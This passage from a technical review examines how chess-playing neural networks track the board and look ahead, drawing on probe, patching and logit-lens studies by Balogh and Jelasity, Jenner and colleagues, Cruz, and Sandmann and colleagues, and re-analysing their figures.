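Shortening the random games to the length of the human games removes most of the drop in accuracy, so comparing human games with full-length random games would greatly exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar play. Even at equal length, the error rate is about 65 times as high on random games (2.62%) as on human games (0.04%). The model makes at least one mistake in nearly one in four random games, compared with one in 256 human games.

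Overlap with the training games doesn't explain the transformer's good result on human games. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test games also occur at the start of a training game, but when Walker and Lyons leave these out, the transformer still gets 99.95% of the states right. Unfamiliar tokens don't explain its poor result on random games either, because every move in the full-length random games also occurs somewhere in the human training games.

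The error rate rises as random play continues. In the full-length random games, the transformer is right 99.99% of the time in the first 20 moves and 89.75% of the time between moves 80 and 100. Human games can last that long, so strange play can cause a substantial error rate without unusual length. Between moves 400 and 420, the transformer gets 96% of the individual labels right but only 0.04% of full answers, because almost every answer contains a few wrong labels. Some of these labels are counters that exceed the values common in human games.

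The ranking of networks can depend on whether the test games are only unfamiliar or also long. Among the four largest networks, Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running memory after each move, ranks second on random games of human length but last on full-length ones. In the full-length games, it places all the pieces correctly in 87% of states, more often than the transformer, but gets the move counters right in only 66%.

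These results suggest that unfamiliar play causes much of the rise seen with Balogh and Jelasity's random openings, and that length contributes more as the games go on. They also suggest that human games contain enough information to learn how moves change the board in most random games. The Lichess network's weakness may therefore come partly from its training objective, since predicting good moves doesn't require it to handle positions that good moves rarely produce.

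### Why Othello gave the opposite ranking

In Othello, the network trained on random games handled detours far better than the one trained on human games, probably in large part because it had about 178 times as many training games. In chess, the human training set is larger than the random one.

Balogh and Jelasity's results on ordinary games show how much this matters. They tested each network on new games from its own source.

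| Training games | Illegal moves in ordinary games |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 3.66% |
| 500,000 human games (Millionbase) | 3.60% |
| 2 million random games | 0.86% |
| 8 million engine games | 0.23% |
| 10 million random games | 0.14% |
| 16 million human games (Lichess) | 0.15% |

Networks trained on 500,000 human games and on 500,000 random games make about the same number of illegal moves. The rate falls steeply with more training games, and among the random-game networks it falls slightly faster than the number of games rises. The largest random set is therefore probably too small to show what random training can achieve in chess. The random-game Othello network, which almost always ranked a legal move first, was trained on twice as many games, and Othello is simpler than chess.

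The two studies also used different criteria. Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction tests can penalise a network for giving weak but legal moves less than 1% probability. When Balogh and Jelasity made a similar comparison in chess with the same threshold, their results agreed with those for Othello. Networks trained on random games matched the rules more closely than those trained on human or engine games.

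Soundness is less demanding in this respect because the network needs only one legal move in each position. A network trained on good players' games can put most of its probability on a few moves that are nearly always legal, and the test then never shows how it would treat the rest. A network trained on random games has to spread its probability over 20 or 30 moves, so the top move may lead by very little and a small error can put an illegal move first.

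This doesn't explain the detour results, because that test also counts only the moves that the network chooses. Frequent detours made the Othello network trained on human games fail almost every time, whereas the Lichess network fails in only about 7% of games when White always plays the least expected move. Likely reasons are the larger training set, familiar openings, and games that the network can finish early.

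### Attacking the board probe

If a network uses its encoded board to choose moves, then positions that make the encoded board wrong should also lead to illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity designed the probe attack to test this. The probes made many more mistakes under the attack than in ordinary games, but the attack beat the Lichess network in only about 6% of games, fewer than the opponent that plays random moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the probed board has little influence on the network's choice of moves.

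Adjusting again for the length of the games changes the comparison. The next table shows, for the random-game network, the share of games with an illegal move divided by the number of moves the network made.

| Opponent | Average moves after the opening | Games with an illegal move | Illegal moves per 1,000 network moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 106.5 | 9.3% | 1.7 |
| Most expected move | 46.7 | 6.0% | 2.6 |
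| Least expected move | 96.7 | 25.6% | 5.3 |
| Probe attack | 43.9 | 13.4% | 6.1 |
| Illegal-reply attack | 51.5 | 44.5% | 17.3 |

The probe attack causes illegal moves at more than three times the rate of random play. Its overall success rate looks low partly because 38.2% of its games end early with a wrong prediction that the game is over. So positions that confuse this probe tend to be ones where the network makes illegal moves. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because crowded positions might be difficult for both the probe and the move prediction.

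The attack is also an imprecise test of influence, because it looks for the largest error over the whole board, which may involve pieces irrelevant to the network's next move. A network that mistook a knight on a8 for a bishop could still play a legal pawn move on the other side of the board.

### Illegal moves on the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity next checked whether each illegal move that the probe attack had forced would have been legal on the board that the probe reads from the network. If the network relied on a mistaken board, we would expect its illegal moves to be legal on that board.

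Their paper defines the figures in its table in two incompatible ways. In the caption, they are the share of forced illegal moves that are *legal* on the probed board, but in the main text they are the share that are *illegal* on it. The figure for the Lichess network is 0.193, so 81% of its forced illegal moves are illegal on the probed board under the caption's definition, but only 19% are under the main text's.

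The caption must be right that the figures give the share of illegal moves that the probe allows. Some of the networks have a jointly trained probe that reads the board almost perfectly in ordinary games, so a move that is illegal on the real board should nearly always be illegal on the probe's board too. The figure for the Lichess network with a joint probe is 0.023, which is implausibly low for the share of moves that the probe rules out. The figures also fall as piece accuracy rises, from 0.386 to 0.279 and 0.144 for the networks trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the probe is closer to the truth than the network's move prediction, which follows only if the caption is right.

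So in most cases where the network chooses an illegal move, the board readable in the network at that point rules out the move. One explanation is that the network doesn't use this board. Another is that it uses the board but computes the legal moves incorrectly, as a player may see every piece and still overlook a pin.

The kinds of mistakes fit the second explanation fairly well. Balogh and Jelasity sorted them into seven types. Only two, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. The most common types include moving a piece that has no legal move, for example because it can't stop a check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. The illegal-reply attack produces these rule-related errors especially often. Networks trained on random games have the most trouble with king moves, whose legality depends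 on every square the enemy attacks. However, Balogh and Jelasity note that a wrong board could also cause these errors.

### Whether the probed board has a causal role

Balogh and Jelasity also analyzed gradients at the activations that the probe and the move prediction share. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase an error fastest. For each network, they computed one gradient for the probe's error and one for the move prediction's error, then averaged the cosine distance between them over 10,000 games. A distance of 0 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000.

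These activations come from the network's last layer, which makes the result much less surprising. In a small example, an earlier layer holds a number $b$ that encodes whether a piece stands on e7. The network uses it to compute $q = h(b)$, the score for moving that piece, and then passes both to the last layer as $x = (b, q)$. The probe reads only $b$ and the move prediction reads only $q$, so the gradients are

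$$g_{\text{probe}} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_B}{\partial b},\,0\right), \qquad g_{\text{move}} = \left(0,\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{NT}}{\partial q}\right)$$

They are exactly perpendicular, even though the network worked out the move from the board. Changing $b$ in the earlier layer would change the move, but changing it in the last layer would have no effect because no later layer could use it.

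Gradients are also often nearly perpendicular simply because the last layer has 768 activations. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ in magnitude. The low averages still show that the probe and the move prediction don't depend on the same few directions in that layer.

The joint probes provide stronger evidence for Balogh and Jelasity's view. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, joint training raised piece accuracy from 0.60 to 0.95, but the share of legal moves in ordinary games fell slightly, from 96.3% to 96.1%. If poor board tracking had been causing the illegal moves, improving it should have reduced them. However, the network may already have represented the board fairly well in its middle layers, and joint training may have taught it only to carry that representation through to the final layer. Fitting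 probes to the middle layers of the networks trained with and without the joint probes would show whether this happened.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude in their abstract that the extracted boards have no causal role in the next-token predictions of most of their networks. Elsewhere they more cautiously describe a limited causal connection, which is closer to what the experiments support. None of these experiments involves changing the encoded board inside a network and observing the effect on its moves.

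Li and colleagues' edits to an Othello network changed its predicted moves to fit the edited board, but those edits began in the middle of the network, well before the last layer. Karvonen's edits also worked on a chess network trained on the same Lichess games. His network reads single characters and has a different number of layers, but the success of his edits makes it unlikely that training on these games generally produces a board representation that the network doesn't use.

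Balogh and Jelasity's probes also use different labels from Karvonen's, classifying pieces as white or black rather than relative to the player to move. White-or-black labels cause less trouble in chess than in Othello, probably because chess pieces don't change colour. But a network could encode the board both ways and use only the version relative to the player to move. Attacking or editing the white-or-black version would then have little effect on the network's moves.

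Balogh and Jelasity (2026) have published all 48 networks and 24 of the probes in *chess-models*, so other researchers could settle much of this without training new networks. They could use Karvonen's labels to fit probes to the middle layers of the Lichess network, remove one piece at a time from the encoded board, and check whether the network's moves change accordingly. Repeating this test after both familiar and random openings would also show whether the network stops using its encoded board in strange positions or keeps using one that has become wrong.

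## Leela Chess Zero and look-ahead in selected puzzles

Balogh and Jelasity searched for positions that make a chess network fail. To test whether Leela's network looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues instead kept only puzzles that the network solves. On these puzzles, a probe can read where the player's next move after the current one will land, with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network sometimes works out future moves, but it reveals almost nothing about how often. ("Leela" here again means the network without its search.)

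### How the filter works

The puzzles come from Lichess, where a program extracts them from human games. Each has a single winning move and a best line of play for both sides. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each turn by either player as one move.

Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle if it met three conditions. To remove easy puzzles, they required that a smaller network (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million) give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50% when the line reached it. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move is unpredictable if the opponent has several good replies. About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) met all three conditions.

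In the later conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that they left out puzzles Leela failed to solve because it isn't clear which line to look for in them. When Leela solves a puzzle, they can look for signs of the correct line, but when it fails, it may be following any of many wrong ones.

### Reading the third move

Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The probe receives the square $t_1$ where the first move lands, which anyone can read from Leela's output, and predicts the square $t_3$ where the third move lands:

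$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}+c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are the probe's weights. The probe scores each square based on how its activations match those on $t_1$, and picks the square with the highest score.

Jenner and colleagues fitted the probe on 70% of the puzzles and scored it on the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained control. So the probe can't work out the tactics from the board by itself. (The 92% covers only the landing square. A separate probe predicts which square the piece comes from.)

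The small network, which is trained but fails these puzzles, would be a more demanding control. Fitting a similar probe to it would show how much of the 92% comes from general chess knowledge. For example, third moves often land near the enemy king, and any decent chess network probably encodes which squares those are.

The researchers also tested whether Leela uses the information. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original board but replacing the activations on one square with those from the altered board. They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

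Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, apart from that one, the first move's landing square and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

The attention head L12H12 passes information between squares using 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In over 10% of the puzzles, zeroing only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. An effect this large would be hard to explain if the third move played no part in how Leela selects the first.

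### Why the filter can't give a rate

Choosing puzzles that Leela solves is legitimate for showing that look-ahead exists, because that requires only some positions where it happens. The filter uses only the networks' move probabilities, and the researchers say they didn't tune it on the results of their probes or patching. A network that found the same first moves by recognising familiar patterns could also pass the filter, but there would be no reason for its activations to reveal the third move so accurately.

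How often the mechanism operates is a different matter. Suppose a filter keeps a share $q$ of positions, the probe scores $s$ on them, and it would score $u$ on the rest. The overall score is

$$R = qs + (1-q)u$$

If the filter keeps 5% of positions and the probe scores 92% on them, its overall score is $R = 0.046 + 0.95u$, where $u$ is its score on the discarded positions. Nobody has measured $u$, so $R$ could be anywhere from 4.6% to 99.6%. This filter actually kept 2.5%, which widens the range to between 2.3% and 99.8%. Both ranges cover only puzzles, not ordinary positions.

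A modest random sample would greatly narrow the range. If the probe were right on 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen positions from the discarded 95%, the overall score would be about 33%, give or take 3 points. But many ordinary positions have no single best line, so the researcher would first have to decide what counts as the right third move. One option is the third move in the line Leela would play for both sides. A high score would still show only that the third move can be decoded, not that Leela uses it.

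The filter also changes the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The share is 47% among the original puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects when the two squares differ, so the 92% would probably be lower on the original mix.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

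Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by where the moves land and repeated the patching experiments on each type. (Cruz reused the filtered puzzles but gives the small network's thresholds as 5% and 70% instead of 10% and 50%, so the exact filter is uncertain.)

| Where three consecutive moves land | Effect of patching the last move's square |
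|---|---|
| The opponent replies on the player's square, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| Three different squares | Moderate |
| The player lands on the square the opponent has just moved to | Weak |

The same order holds for the third and fifth moves of a line, and roughly for the seventh. The attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square. In three-move puzzles of the other two types, no head has a strong effect. L12H12 therefore probably stood out in the original study partly because 83% of the puzzles were of the type where it matters most. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

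To test longer lines, Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The probe became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly more accurate than a probe of an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

The choice of puzzles may explain some of this decline. To find enough long puzzles, Cruz dropped the requirement that the small network assign a high probability to the opponent's first reply, and required Leela to assign high probabilities only to the first three moves. A seventh move depends on three replies by the opponent. If Leela's line differs from the puzzle's solution in any of these replies, the probe is marked wrong even when it correctly reads Leela's line.

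Cruz also looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move leads to a clear continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, which suggests that Leela compares the two lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the network reasons in parallel, based on a method that breaks its computation into simpler parts. Because so few puzzles qualified, Cruz's result is evidence that Leela can compare lines, but not that it usually does.

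### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues excluded every puzzle that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined these failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and found that Leela often has the right move partway through its computation, then drops it.

A method called the logit lens gives a full set of move probabilities at every layer without a fitted probe. To read layer 8, for example, it zeroes out everything the later layers would add and passes the result to the part of the network that normally produces the move probabilities. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the early and middle layers mostly give the highest probability to a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The sacrifice first becomes the most probable move at layer 9, at 15%, and ends at 71%.

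The moves read in this way are real chess moves, and they get better in later layers. When Sandmann and colleagues played the layers against each other, the rating rose from 351 at the input to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

They call a puzzle forgotten if some earlier layer solves it but the final output doesn't. On 10,000 general Lichess puzzles, the full network solves 88.6%. Sandmann and colleagues show the number of forgotten puzzles only in a graph, but we can work it out from a later experiment, in which an edit to the activations solved 519 of the roughly 1,140 failures. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. If $F$ is the number of forgotten puzzles, then

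$$0.624F + 0.344(1140-F) = 519$$

so $F$ is about 450. Leela therefore forgets the solution in about 4.5% of all the puzzles, which is 40% of its failures.

Using essentially the same filter for hard puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. The forgotten puzzles make up 27% of that total, compared with about 5% for the general puzzles. The criteria for the hard and general sets differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

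### Which puzzles Leela forgets

The forgotten puzzles are mostly ones in which the winning move looks risky.

| Property of the 8,648 hard forgotten puzzles | Share |
|---|---|
| The correct line involves a sacrifice | 87.3% |
| The correct move is a capture | 77.9% |
| The correct move gives check | 76.9% |
| Leela plays a quiet move instead | 68.3% |
| The correct line ends in checkmate | 45.6% |

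The 87.3% is less informative than it looks, because the filter selects for sacrifices even among solved puzzles. In the general puzzles, which allow a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Given the estimate of 450 forgotten puzzles, Leela forgets roughly 10% of the puzzles with a sacrifice and 3% of those without one, again excluding puzzles that no layer solves.

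Some of the forgotten solutions might never have involved look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues read the network at fifteen points before the output and found that the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves. A layer that favours captures and checks will get many sacrifices right without look-ahead, and the puzzle counts as forgotten if the final output is a more cautious move. But in 63.4% of the hard forgotten puzzles, the right move is still the top choice just before the network's last processing step, so most of these solutions are not early choices that were quickly dropped in later layers.

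Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Untrained controls were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of this gap comes from the positions. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

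They then took the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the connection, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, it stayed first, and look-ahead through other heads, simpler patterns, or both may have supported it.

### Learned caution

To find out what displaces the right move, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favours things like king safety. They used scores from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero's concept probes. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and the move changes a score $c$ by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference for that score is

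$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these tendencies safety priors. A prior here is a general preference, learned from many games, that can be sensible on average but wrong in a particular position.

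The researchers tested this explanation by shifting the activations at the second-to-last layer in a direction that makes Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. They had computed the direction from positions in ordinary play, not from puzzles. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the hard forgotten puzzles. Among the general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

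This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that the push only uncovers solutions look-ahead had already found, because the push also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so a push towards aggression will find some solutions that Leela had never computed. The push could easily do harm in ordinary games. The network's last layer drops many correct sacrifices, but it also raises playing strength by about 600 rating points.

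Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether training had taught Leela to avoid these moves. The network learns to match the results of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution. They suggest that such positions hardly ever occurred in training and that Leela applies patterns from ordinary games to them, so the failures would come from a distribution shift between its training games and the puzzles.

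Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks as well, but they tested the causes in only one.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The findings of Jenner and colleagues and of Sandmann and colleagues are compatible. Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela ever computes future moves and uses them. Sandmann and colleagues found the same mechanism, but also found that its result doesn't always determine Leela's move. Jenner and colleagues could not have discovered this because they filtered out every puzzle in which Leela's final choice was wrong.

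The difference is easy to miss because both questions concern the same two events, a readable third move and a correct first move. On the solved puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, the third move is readable 90% of the time. To estimate how often Leela plays the right move when the third move is readable, we have to add the forgotten puzzles:

$$\frac{0.90\times 23{,}601}{0.90\times 23{,}601+0.79\times 8{,}648}\approx 0.76$$

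On these hard puzzles, Leela plays the right move in about three quarters of the cases where a probe can read the correct continuation. This rough estimate is probably too high because it leaves out puzzles that no layer solves, and a probe might read the correct continuation in some of those too.
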